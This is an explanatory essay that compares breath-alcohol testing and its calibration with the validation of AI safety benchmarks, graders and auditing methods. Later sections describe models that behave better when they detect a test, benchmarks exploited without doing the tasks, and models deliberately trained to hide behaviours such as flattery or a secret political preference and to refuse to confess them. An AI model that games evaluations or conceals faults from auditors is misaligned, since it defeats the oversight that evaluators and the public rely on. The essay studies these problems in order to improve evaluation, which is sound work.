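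The lowest ratio in the group was 2,125 and the highest 2,765, so the breath test understated everyone's blood alcohol level. A breath reading of 0.080 would correspond to a blood level between 0.081 and 0.105. This supports the usual defence of the 2,100 figure, that it favours the driver, but the researchers deliberately waited until absorption was over. Jones and Cowan think the average would probably have been below 2,100 if they had tested people earlier, and a driver stopped ten minutes after leaving a bar may well still be absorbing alcohol.

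According to Jones and Cowan, several studies of arrested drivers mostly found averages nearer 2,300 or 2,400 than 2,100. One of these studies, Jones and Andersson's *Variability of the Blood/Breath Alcohol Ratio in Drinking Drivers* (1996), compared blood and breath from 799 people arrested in Sweden. Arrested drivers also seem to vary more than volunteers. In New Zealand, measurements from more than 21,000 drivers had a standard deviation of about 250, twice the Texas figure, even after a correction for the delay between the two tests. Some of the extra spread probably comes from that delay, because people eliminate alcohol at different speeds. A ratio of 1,800 would be almost five standard deviations below the Texas average but only about two and a half below New Zealand's, so drivers like the one in the first row of the table are probably rare but do exist.

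In *Variability in the Blood/Breath Alcohol Ratio and Implications for Evidentiary Purposes* (2013), Jaffe, Siman-tov and colleagues tried to reproduce field conditions with 61 volunteers and 242 pairs of tests. Blood and breath levels had a correlation of 0.983, which remained strong after the researchers adjusted for the stage of absorption. But correlation measures only whether two numbers rise and fall together, so an instrument that read 10 per cent low for everyone could still correlate perfectly with blood levels. For a driver under the limit, the more relevant result is the specificity of 93 per cent, which means that about 7 in 100 breath results were above the cut-off when the blood level was below it.

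All these comparisons use venous blood alcohol as the true value, which is debatable. The brain receives arterial blood, and the National District Attorneys Association notes that venous blood may sometimes reflect impairment less well. When blood and breath tests disagree, the breath test could therefore be the better guide to the driver's impairment.

### Writing the conversion out of the law

Defence lawyers could use this variation to argue that a client's ratio was below 2,100, and jurors often had trouble following the conversion. In the early 1970s the toxicologist Kurt Dubowski proposed avoiding the conversion by defining the limit in terms of breath. Most American states now define the offence in both breath and blood units.

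Until 1990, California's statute prohibited driving with 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, so prosecutors had to convert every breath result. The amended statute, quoted in *People v. Ireland*, added "or grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath". After that, a driver who reached 0.08 on the breath measure had committed the offence whatever their blood alcohol level. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that evidence about varying blood-to-breath ratios was irrelevant to this charge, because the legislature had written the 2,100-to-1 ratio into the definition of the offence.

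The ratio still matters for the older charge of driving under the influence, where the prosecution must prove impairment. California law presumes that a driver with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 or more was under the influence, but the driver can rebut the presumption. In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the California Supreme Court allowed defendants facing this charge to present evidence that ratios vary.

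A California jury convicted a driver named Vangelder of the per se offence but could not agree on whether he was under the influence. Prosecutors had also accused him of driving at more than 100 miles an hour. He showed few signs of impairment in the field sobriety test, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office, and the station instrument gave two readings of 0.08. The trial judge had stopped defence experts from testifying that breath tests are inherently inaccurate. The California Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2013, though defendants can still argue that a particular machine malfunctioned.

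The British limit shows that the ratio was a choice. Britain's blood limit of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres is the same as the American 0.08, but when the country introduced evidential breath instruments in 1983, the government assumed a ratio of 2,300. Dividing 80 milligrams by 2,300 gives 34.78 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, which it rounded up to 35. The higher ratio made the British breath limit slightly stricter than the usual American one, despite the identical blood limits. (As Jones and Cowan explain, Britain does not prosecute below 40 micrograms, to allow for measurement uncertainty.)

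Defining the crime as a breath level settles what the prosecutor must prove, but it doesn't show that drivers at that level are dangerous. The evidence for that comes from studies of crashes. In 1938 Richard Holcomb estimated from more than 2,000 subjects that a blood level of about 0.10 made a crash six times as likely, and 0.15 made it 25 times as likely. A larger study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in the 1960s found that the risk rises significantly from 0.08. That study used the Breathalyzer, so its results connect crashes to breath alcohol directly, whatever each driver's blood-to-breath ratio was. As the evidence grew, the National Safety Council's alcohol committee lowered the level at which it recommended presuming impairment, from 0.15 in 1938 to 0.10 in 1959 and 0.08 in 1971. But a crash study gives only the average risk for drivers at a given level, so a jury could still doubt that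 Vangelder himself was impaired.

### When a score becomes the threshold

An AI developer could copy California and define the danger as the score. A rule that holds back any model scoring above, say, 50 per cent on a named test is easy to apply, and nobody has to argue about what the score means. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, notes that risk thresholds are often measurable indicators such as evaluation results. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a weaker version of such a rule, because its advisory group can still decide that a high-scoring model lacks the capability.

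But such a rule does not show that a higher score means more danger. That is a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. A test has construct validity if its scores depend on the construct and not on something else, such as how the questions are worded. Typical evidence is that the scores agree with other measures of the construct and predict what happens outside the test.

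A breath level is much easier to validate than a capability. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers must infer most of what interests them about an AI system from indirect signs, as psychologists do with personality. The system may also change between tests, and its performance can vary greatly with the context. Numbers can represent capability only if the models have a consistent order. If model A beats model B on one reasonable set of hacking tasks and loses to it on another, it isn't clear that a single scale of hacking ability exists.

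Perrier calls for a formal measurement theory of AI that would define what each test measures and which comparisons its numbers support. The paper is an outline with no experiment. Song and colleagues likewise list metrology, the science of measurement, as an open problem in AI risk assessment. They hope that more precise and repeatable measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins.

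### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how 210 safety benchmarks deal with these problems. The researchers coded each benchmark by hand, recording which risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its results to the real world. They describe their counts as indications of a trend, since another team might have coded some benchmarks differently.

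Most of the benchmarks (170) tested for known risks with prepared prompts. In 166, the main or only measure was a simple pass or fail rate, which treats mild and grave failures alike. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. And 143 tested the model on isolated exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots.

The review also found that 186 benchmarks, or 89 per cent, used fixed test data. This is more a problem of validity than of precision, because a developer can train a model to refuse a known set of prompts, and its score is then poor evidence of how it would respond to others. Yu and colleagues present it as a problem of precision, because scores can change with the random seed, the phrasing of a prompt or the version of the grader, so a small improvement may be noise. But fixed data does not cause that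 noise, and giving every model the same prompts makes the scores easier to compare.

A more basic problem is that, according to Yu and colleagues, the benchmarks typically treat the verdict of an automated labeller or another language model as the truth. Agreement with that verdict cannot show whether models with worse scores do more harm once people use them. Showing that would require calibrating the scores against field outcomes, meaning harm after release, much as the Grand Rapids researchers compared breath levels with crashes. Few benchmarks try anything similar. Yu and colleagues single out MEDFAIR, which links fairness scores for medical AI to established measures of clinical performance.

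They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1 per cent of its hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05 per cent of the total and hateful or toxic requests about 0.14 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by the corresponding share of requests gives roughly one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate. The estimated exposure is therefore about six times as high for hate as for self-harm, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

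Exposure also depends on how many people use a model. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each responded inadequately in 12.5 per cent of cases involving a suicide attempt. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

These calculations resemble the 2,100 ratio more than a crash study. They convert one quantity into another by assuming, in particular, that real users word their requests much as the benchmark does, and they don't use data on people who were actually harmed. Still, an explicit conversion is better than an unstated one because other people can test it. Researchers could show how far drivers' actual ratios differ from 2,100 because the law specified a number. Auditors could similarly ask developers for a written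 estimate of how much danger a given score implies and how uncertain that estimate is.

Calibration will be hardest for the dangers that matter most in decisions to deploy a model. Crash researchers had thousands of collisions to study, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks carried out with AI. Developers could calibrate cyber evaluations against real intrusions, which are more common, but they would still have to assume that the relationship between scores and intrusions also holds for attacks much worse than any in the data.

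### For and against proxies

Despite these problems, a proxy can be better than judging impairment directly. In the 1930s neither scientists nor lawyers could define "under the influence", and many educated people believed that a skilled driver could compensate for alcohol. Jones and Cowan regard a breath or blood test as more reliable evidence that a driver is over the limit than visible signs of drunkenness. A fixed limit also treats drivers with the same reading alike, whatever the officer thinks of them.

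AI developers could benefit in the same way. Anthropic found its judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 more subjective than it would have liked, and a team that wants to release a model can probably skew a judgement more easily than a score. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks but still consider them useful for revealing weaknesses. They propose treating a failure rate as a lower bound on the risk after release and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a structure to carry more than its expected load.

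The main argument against relying on an AI score is that people can change it without changing how dangerous the model is. A driver has few ways to lower a breath reading except drinking less. Hyperventilating lowers it somewhat, but alcohol still passes from the blood into the lungs. No similar physical process connects a benchmark score to harm. A developer who trains a model to refuse the test prompts may improve its score and leave it just as dangerous, and some models may behave better because they detect the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

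California's two charges suggest a compromise. Prosecutors do not have to prove impairment above 0.08, but they can still try to prove it below that level. A developer could add extra safeguards automatically after a high score and still let reviewers hold back a low-scoring model on other evidence. The automatic rule would sometimes delay a model that had only memorised the answers. With the safeguards already in place, the developer could then run a fresh test, as OpenAI did with Astra.

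## Checking an instrument against a known value

A breath reading is useless as evidence of anything if the instrument measures alcohol wrongly. Technicians can detect this error by testing a known sample, but only if they are right about what it contains, so much of calibration consists of proving what is in the jar or cylinder.

### Two substitutes for breath

The older substitute comes from a wet-bath simulator. A retired judge's report, attached to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), describes the state's model as something like a mason jar with machinery in the lid. The jar holds about half a litre of water with a known concentration of ethanol. A heater warms the solution to 34°C, roughly the temperature of breath, and a propeller stirs it. By Henry's law, a predictable amount of ethanol then escapes into the air at the top of the jar, and the technician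 passes that air into the instrument. Each degree changes the alcohol in the air by about 7 per cent, so even a correctly mixed solution gives the wrong sample if the jar is too cool.

The newer substitute is a cylinder of dry gas, usually ethanol in nitrogen. It needs no heating, and an instrument can draw on it automatically during every test, as Minnesota's do (though somebody has to install the cylinder correctly, which in Minnesota did not always happen). Dry gas depends on air pressure instead. Ethanol makes up a fixed share of the molecules in the cylinder, but the instrument measures how much ethanol a given volume holds, and at low pressure that volume holds fewer molecules of every kind. The technician therefore has to correct the figure on the label:

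target value = label × (air pressure on the day / standard air pressure)

Neither substitute is a person's breath, so testing with them shows whether the instrument correctly measures the alcohol in its chamber, but not whether a driver blew properly or had alcohol in the mouth.

### From a national standard to one police station

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the reference standards for measurement in the United States. Its definition of traceability, which the experts in *Cassidy* accepted, applies to a measurement result, not a device. The result must link back to a stated reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty. NIST warns that even an instrument it has calibrated does not automatically give traceable results, because the user must also understand and control the whole measurement process.

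Alaska's calibration chain has two branches, one for the gas and one for the barometers. An outside supplier, accredited as both a calibration laboratory and a producer of reference materials, provides gas cylinders with concentrations traceable to NIST. Dry-gas readings depend on atmospheric pressure, so an accredited laboratory calibrates the barometers. The state crime laboratory uses the cylinders and barometers to calibrate a breath instrument, which can then be used at a police station. There, a control test run alongside each driver's test adds another comparison. An error by the supplier would affect every instrument the crime laboratory calibrates with that supplier's gas.

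### Reading a certificate from Alaska

The Alaska Department of Public Safety's one-page *Breath Alcohol Calibration Report* (2026) covers a DataMaster DMT instrument, serial number 100345. It records that the laboratory received the instrument on 16 December 2025 and that it had no apparent damage.

The as-found data come next and show how the instrument performed before anyone adjusted it. An analyst measured gas from three cylinders, five times each. The as-left data, lower down, show how the instrument performed after the laboratory finished with it in February 2026. The table gives the averages, in grams per 210 litres, for the three concentrations that appear in both sets.

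| Cylinder label | Target in December | Average as found | Average as left in February | Uncertainty of the as-left result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | ±0.002 |
| 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.080 | ±0.004 |
| 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.288 | 0.300 | ±0.012 |

The instrument's reading of 0.077 was about 1.3 per cent below that day's target of 0.078. Comparing it with the labelled value of 0.080 would overstate the error as 3.75 per cent. The certificate does not explain why the target was lower than the label, but the reason is almost certainly air pressure. The barometer stood at 29.22 inches of mercury against a standard of 29.92, and 0.080 × 29.22/29.92 is 0.078. By February the pressure had risen to 29.87 and the targets were back at the labelled values.

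In court, as-found results are evidence about drivers who have already taken the test, because they show the instrument in the condition in which the police used it, while as-left results are evidence about drivers tested afterwards. A technician who adjusted the instrument before measuring it would destroy the evidence about past tests. Engineers can make the same mistake with an evaluation harness. If they fix a bug before running a set of known answers through the broken version, they may never learn which published scores the bug affected.

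A note below the as-found figures records that the instrument failed a check twice because of errors in its filter wheel, passed on the third attempt and needed repair. The Alaska Department of Public Safety's *Breath Alcohol Calibration Report* (2026) for a second instrument, 100392, has a similar note. That instrument averaged 0.078, exactly the target value, on gas from the same lot on the same day, yet the analyst wrote that it needed adjustment because an internal standard was off by more than 3 per cent. Both instruments were giving nearly correct readings while something inside them was going wrong. A known sample tests the output on one occasion and may not reveal a part that is about to fail.

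In the last lines, the laboratory says it is 95 per cent confident that its calibration result at 0.080 is within 0.004 of the true value. It adds that this uncertainty applies to the calibration, not to readings of anyone's breath.

### The missing thermometer in New Jersey

The certificates from Alaska show a complete calibration chain, but 20,667 people in New Jersey learned that a link might be missing from the chain behind their breath tests.

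The state used Dräger's Alcotest 7110, and a State Police coordinator recalibrated each instrument every six months. The coordinator heated four simulators, which held solutions with concentrations from 0.04 to 0.16, for an hour. The coordinator then had to put a NIST-traceable digital thermometer into each jar and confirm that the solution was within 0.2 degrees of 34°C. If any solution was outside that range, the calibration stopped.

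The jar's temperature mattered because of the next step, when the coordinator connected the 0.10 simulator and started the calibrate function, which sets the instrument to read 0.10 for whatever vapour it receives. If the jar was at 33°C, the vapour would hold about 0.093 but the instrument would be set to read it as 0.100, and its readings would be about 7 per cent high until the next calibration. A driver whose true level was 0.075 would get a reading of 0.075 × 1.07, or 0.080, and would be over the limit. (The court's opinion gives 0.082 for this example, which would require an error of about 9 per cent.) A jar that was too warm would make readings low and clear some drivers who were over the limit. Within the permitted 0.2 degrees, the error is about 1.4 per cent, or 0.001 at the limit.

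In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator with skipping the thermometer check when calibrating three instruments the previous October and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. He had calibrated instruments in five counties over about seven years. The procedure did not require anyone to record the thermometer's reading, so nobody could prove which of his other calibrations had included the check, and the allegation about three instruments came to affect 20,667 people. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty to drink-driving eleven days before the charges, based solely on her reading, and she asked to withdraw her plea.

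The state argued that the thermometer was redundant. Dräger's own temperature probes also measured the solutions during calibration, and the instrument had to read the three other concentrations correctly afterwards. A final check used a fresh bottle and a different probe. According to a witness from Dräger, a bad calibration could go undetected only if two probes, four simulators and four bottles of solution all failed together, in matching directions and by matching amounts. He called this "pretty unimaginable". No other state that used the Alcotest required the thermometer.

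The argument is very strong if the ten parts are independent. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 100 billion billion. But Dräger had made and certified both probes and all four simulators. The defence's expert, Andreas Stolz, pointed out that if Dräger had mistakenly set them all to treat 33°C as 34°C, they would agree with one another perfectly. Correct bottles would not expose the error, because each would give off 7 per cent too little alcohol and the miscalibrated instrument would add it back. A single mistake by Dräger could therefore hide the error, and if the chance of that mistake were 1 in 100, the chance of a hidden error would also be 1 in 100.

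Thomas Brettell, the chemist who wrote the procedure, testified for the state and agreed that an undetected error was very unlikely. But he had required the thermometer because he did not want to rely on Dräger's word that its equipment worked.

The probes also did not meet the definition of traceability. Dräger checked them against thermometers that it described as traceable, but it stated no uncertainty for the probes' readings. It also tested each probe only at 34°C. As Stolz explained, a probe stuck at that value would pass the test and then show 34°C in any jar.

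In November 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that results from instruments calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. It ordered the state to notify everyone affected and vacated Cassidy's conviction, though she had died by then. Nobody had shown that her reading, or anyone else's, was wrong. The state lost because it had the burden of proof and could not quantify the added uncertainty. The ruling excluded a lot of evidence because of a risk that was probably small, but the court had no way to measure that risk.

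Evaluators can make the same mistake as New Jersey. A developer might report that a model passed ten separate safety tests, but if the same language model graded all ten, one flaw in the grader could produce ten false passes.

### Known answers for AI graders

The closest equivalent to a simulator for an AI grader is an attempt whose correct verdict people already know. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used such attempts to audit the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent and changes records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce, and checks the model's replies for required phrases.

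Chen's audit has eight checks. Five are invariants, rules that a sound grader should obey on any task, and three are controls with known answers. Chen tested the checks by deliberately putting faults into graders, a technique software engineers call fault injection. Chen tried 21 faulty versions, in seven classes, on three targets: τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the sound grader, and the checks caught 54 of those. They raised no alarm on the sound grader. The right-hand column of the table counts the combinations that only one check caught.

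| Check | Type | Caught by this check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grading does not change the database | Invariant | 0 |
| Grading twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | Invariant | 0 |
| The order of grading does not matter | Invariant | 9 |
| If the grader crashes, it restores the database and reports the error | Invariant | 6 |
| After the session, the database is still as the model left it | Invariant | 0 |
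| An attempt that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails | Control | 15 |
| The reference solution passes | Control | 0 |
| An acceptable alternative spelling passes | Control | 5 |

The do-nothing attempt, the equivalent of the air blank in a breath test, was the most useful single check. The reference solution, the equivalent of the control gas, caught no faults that the other checks missed. These results may reflect the choice of faults more than the value of the checks, because most of the faults made the grader too lenient, and a lenient grader also passes the reference solution.

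All three misses involved the same fault, a grader that hides its crashes. The check for crashes found none and returned "not applicable." In a separate trial, none of the checks detected a grader that accepted a required number when it appeared as part of a longer number. Chen built all the injected faults, so 54 out of 57 does not estimate how many unknown faults the audit would find.

A real fault also turned up. To work out the right answer, τ-bench's grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the model's version. This is harmless when the benchmark's own software does the scoring, because it records the model's result before the reset. Chen's harness, however, scored each session again after it ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so a model that had only said goodbye could get credit for the correct database.

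Chen could not rerun the 4,320 sessions under identical conditions, but replayed the models' recorded actions on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. The replay seems trustworthy because it exactly reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses and the verdicts on 137 sessions that the fault could not have affected.

The error also differed from model to model, so no single correction would have repaired the scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 34 percentage points and dropped from first place to third of four. Qwen3.7-Plus lost 25 and moved up to first, though its lead over the runner-up was too small to be meaningful. A breath instrument that reads 7 per cent high does so for every driver, so a technician who knows the error can correct for it.

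Chen tried the audit on AppWorld, an independently built benchmark, but it did not work. Testing the grader requires a finished task that people know to be correct, and AppWorld creates its reference result only inside its own run, where an outside auditor cannot reach it. Three of the 21 tasks set aside for the trial looked usable but turned out to be false positives. The Alcotest has a port at the back where a coordinator can connect a simulator, and AppWorld has no equivalent. An auditor or regulator could ask for a documented way to feed a finished attempt into the grader and read the verdict. Including this at the start would take a benchmark's designers little effort, and without it an outsider may not be able to check the grader.

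### Wrong answer keys and unearned scores

A reference solution can be wrong, like a mislabelled cylinder. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses language models to check for conflicts between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped to review the tasks. In one task, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instructions. In another, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

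The 12 defects do not show how many others BenchGuard missed, because nobody had an independent list to compare them with. A second benchmark, BIXBench, offers a better test because experts had already revised some of its biology tasks. Together, five models found 83.3 per cent of the 24 problems the experts had fixed, and auditing 50 tasks cost less than $15. Tu and colleagues did not establish how many of BenchGuard's other warnings were false alarms, so a person still has to check them. BenchGuard also works largely by comparing the parts of a task with one another, so it could overlook a mistake that all the parts share, as the Dräger probes would have.

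Errors of this kind usually make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous direction in a safety evaluation.

The opposite error is a high score that the model did not earn. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It succeeded to some degree on all ten benchmarks tested and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. It also recorded 219 distinct flaws, many caused by poor separation between the model's workspace and the grader.

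A do-nothing attempt would not necessarily expose these flaws, because a grader can correctly fail an idle model and still pass one that interferes with the grader. A full set of controls therefore needs a third kind of attempt, which tries to get the score without doing the work. BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark by alternating between attacking and patching it. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10 per cent, and two of the four had none left within three rounds. However, the patched benchmarks were tested with the same tool that had attacked them, so a different attacker might still succeed.

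### Models with known faults

Most of these checks test whether a grader recognises completed work. Many safety evaluations look for something less definite, such as whether a model deceives its users or secretly favours one side. To calibrate such a test, an evaluator needs a model known to have the fault. Researchers make such models by deliberately training a fault into an ordinary model, and they call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

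*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study that used a published faulty model much as the police use a control sample. The study was about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Before spending money on the main experiment, the researchers ran their automated judge on the faulty model's answers, and they would have stopped if it had rated fewer than 15 per cent as misaligned. It rated 24 per cent as misaligned, and none of 400 answers from the untouched original model. On a smaller sample, three published faulty models scored 7, 18 and 29 per cent, so the choice of reference model can determine whether the judge passes.

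*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of reference models for hidden behaviour. Its 56 models are copies of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, and each of those was combined with two methods of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the ten was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generates many varied prompts for the model to continue.

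The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the fault. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent. A single detection rate for an auditing method is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the faults used to test it.

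### How much a pass is worth

Detection rates matter because most decisions to release a model follow a pass. The share of faulty models that a test catches is its sensitivity. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have a certain fault and that 95 per cent of sound models pass. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, and 855 of the sound ones pass. If the test catches 60 per cent of the faulty models, the other 40 pass too, so a model that has passed still has a 40 in 895 chance of being faulty. In general:

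chance of a fault after a pass = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + (1 − f)p]

Here f is the share of models with the fault, s is the sensitivity and p is the share of sound models that pass.

| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 78 | 8.3% |
| 35.5% | 64 or 65 | 7.0% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

The top two rows use rates from AuditBench, and in both a pass barely lowers the 10 per cent chance of a fault that the evaluator assumed at the start. These rates are only a rough fit, because AuditBench's investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour and had to name it, whereas a release test has to establish whether there is a fault at all. The 10 per cent is also invented, and nobody knows what share of models really have a fault such as deception.

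Even if a test caught 99 per cent of faults, this would be hard to confirm. If an evaluator tries the test on 20 faulty models and it catches them all, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its sensitivity is above 86 per cent. To be equally confident that its sensitivity is above 99 per cent, the evaluator would need it to catch every one of about 300 faulty models, each an independent example of the fault. AuditBench has 56 models with 14 behaviours. Claims of very high sensitivity to hidden faults probably go beyond what anyone has measured so far.

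### Planted faults and natural ones

The ethanol in a cylinder is the same substance as the ethanol in a driver's breath. But a fault planted in a model organism may have little in common with one that arises by accident during ordinary training, so a test that finds the planted fault may miss the accidental one. Medical laboratories have a similar problem with artificial blood samples. They call a reference material commutable if it behaves in the test like a real patient's sample. Nobody has shown that model organisms are commutable.

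Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault could be spread more widely.

Planted faults can also be too hard to find, because the training may damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' general conversation scored 86 per cent of the original model's score, and the naturalness of their written reasoning only 47 per cent. Some had learned to answer with a single yes or no and could no longer explain a decision. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler training method, the models recovered most of what they had lost. One technique for reading a model's internal states also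 tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage had apparently made the fault harder to detect with that technique.

Their proposal amounts to a certificate for the reference model, which should show the fault only when it is supposed to, keep the original's general abilities, and produce writing and internal activity that do not give it away. They also recommend blending the faulty model's weights with the original's, which weakens the side effects. Blending could also help find the faintest fault that a test detects, a use they do not discuss. An evaluator could mix a series of models with strong, moderate and faint versions of one fault, much as New Jersey's coordinators tested each instrument at several concentrations.

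However, these criteria compare a planted fault with the original model, not with a natural fault. The best evidence for commutability would come from faults that developers discover by accident. If developers kept copies of the models with those faults, later evaluators could check whether a test that detects the planted version of a fault also detects the natural one.

### Traceability without a physical standard

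Deceptiveness has no standard unit, so a chain of AI measurements cannot end in a physical unit, as a chain of temperature measurements does. It could still end in an object that people agree to use as a reference. The World Health Organization does this for many vaccines and hormones, whose strength has no simple physical unit. It keeps a reference batch and assigns it a number of units by agreement, and laboratories compare their own products with that batch.

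The equivalent for AI would be a fixed set of reference models and known-answer attempts, with a version number and a digital fingerprint that reveals any change. A developer would run the set through its harness before an evaluation and after every change to the grader or the scaffold. Each published score would then link to a version of the harness, and that version would link to its results on the reference set. Those results would link to a stated detection rate for each kind of fault, with its uncertainty. Chen has built a small part of this by tying every reported figure to a fingerprinted archive from which others can recalculate it.

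Such a chain would make scores comparable but not necessarily accurate. Two laboratories could agree exactly on the reference set and both miss a fault that nobody had thought to include. Unlike a temperature scale, the set would also become less useful over time, because developers could tune their tests to it once it was public. Its maintainers would need to keep some models private and replace them regularly.

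It also matters who provides the known value. Anthropic staff helped build AuditBench, so a check of Anthropic's own auditing tools would be more convincing if it used faulty models built by someone else. For the same reason, Brettell wanted a thermometer that Dräger had not made.

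## Operator procedure and test conditions

A well-calibrated breath instrument measures the alcohol in whatever air reaches its chamber. If that air has picked up alcohol from the driver's mouth, or comes from a short, shallow breath, the result can be misleading even when the instrument is accurate. Much of the operator's procedure is meant to get air from deep in the lungs into the chamber and to keep the surroundings from disturbing the measurement. Similarly, the conditions of an AI evaluation run, such as the prompt and the computer's memory, can change a score even when the grader works perfectly.

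### Alcohol in the mouth

A recent drink leaves alcohol on the lining of the mouth, and exhaled breath picks it up. Modell, Taylor and Lee measured the effect in *Breath alcohol values following mouthwash use* (1993). Two minutes after people rinsed with Listerine, their readings averaged the equivalent of 0.24, three times the usual American limit. The readings fell roughly exponentially and were well below the limit within about ten minutes.

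Suppose mouth alcohol declines exponentially, halving every two and a half minutes. A reading of 0.24 at two minutes would drop to about 0.007 at fifteen minutes and 0.002 at twenty. On these assumptions, the common fifteen-minute observation period removes nearly all of the error from a last sip, and the twenty minutes that New Jersey requires remove little more. The minute that may have been missing in *Baker* would have changed the reading by only about 0.002. Baker's tooth, packed with alcohol-based drops, was the bigger worry because it could have kept releasing alcohol throughout the wait.

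Operators also watch for burping and vomiting, which can bring alcohol up from the stomach, and restart the observation period if they see either. The danger from reflux may be small. Kechagias and colleagues (1999) provoked reflux in ten patients with severe disease by pressing on their abdomens, and concluded that reflux was highly unlikely to falsely raise an evidential result, although a study of ten patients cannot rule out rare cases.

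The observation is the weak point, since an officer filling in forms may miss a burp. Many instruments therefore also track the alcohol level during the blow. With air from the lungs, the level rises and then flattens, while mouth alcohol tends to cause an early peak and then a fall. But a driver who has been drinking produces both patterns at once, and the rise from lung air can hide the fall from mouth alcohol.

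An AI evaluation that starts each attempt on a clean machine needs no waiting period, because no files from an earlier attempt remain.

### How the driver blows

How a person breathes just before the test can change the result. In a 1982 experiment, the forensic scientist A. W. Jones found that holding the breath for 30 seconds raised the alcohol concentration in the next breath by about 16 per cent, and that 20 seconds of rapid breathing lowered it by about 11 per cent. Holding a breath could therefore raise a driver's reading from 0.070 to 0.081, and rapid breathing could lower one from 0.085 to 0.076.

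Breath-test instruments can reject a poor sample, though they can't control what a driver does before blowing. New Jersey's Alcotest 7110 required at least 1.5 litres of air over at least 4.5 seconds, and the alcohol level had to level off before the instrument accepted the sample. These requirements guard against a short puff, which would give a low reading.

People with small lungs have to exhale a larger share of their air to meet the 1.5-litre minimum, so the sample comes from deeper in the lungs and tends to give a higher reading. Some people cannot exhale that much at all. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court lowered the minimum to 1.2 litres for women over 60.

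### Temperature and radio signals

A station instrument works indoors and heats its own chamber, so the weather has little effect on it. A handheld device at the roadside is more affected, because cold slows the chemical reaction in a fuel cell and moisture carrying alcohol can condense on cold surfaces. Manufacturers correct for the sensor's temperature and specify the temperature range in which the device may be used.

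SUD.UA's *In Poltava Region, Police Lost a Drunk Driving Case in Court* (2026), a report on a legal news site, describes a ruling of 24 April 2026 in which a Ukrainian appeal court acquitted a driver because the temperature on the breath-test printout didn't match weather records. A handheld Dräger 6810 had measured 0.42 per mille (roughly 0.04 in the American unit), about twice Ukraine's limit of 0.2. The printout recorded 11°C, but the regional weather service put the air temperature between −1.5 and −0.7°C. The Poltava Court of Appeal took the gap of nearly 12 degrees as a sign of a malfunction or improper use, gave the driver the benefit of the doubt and closed the case.

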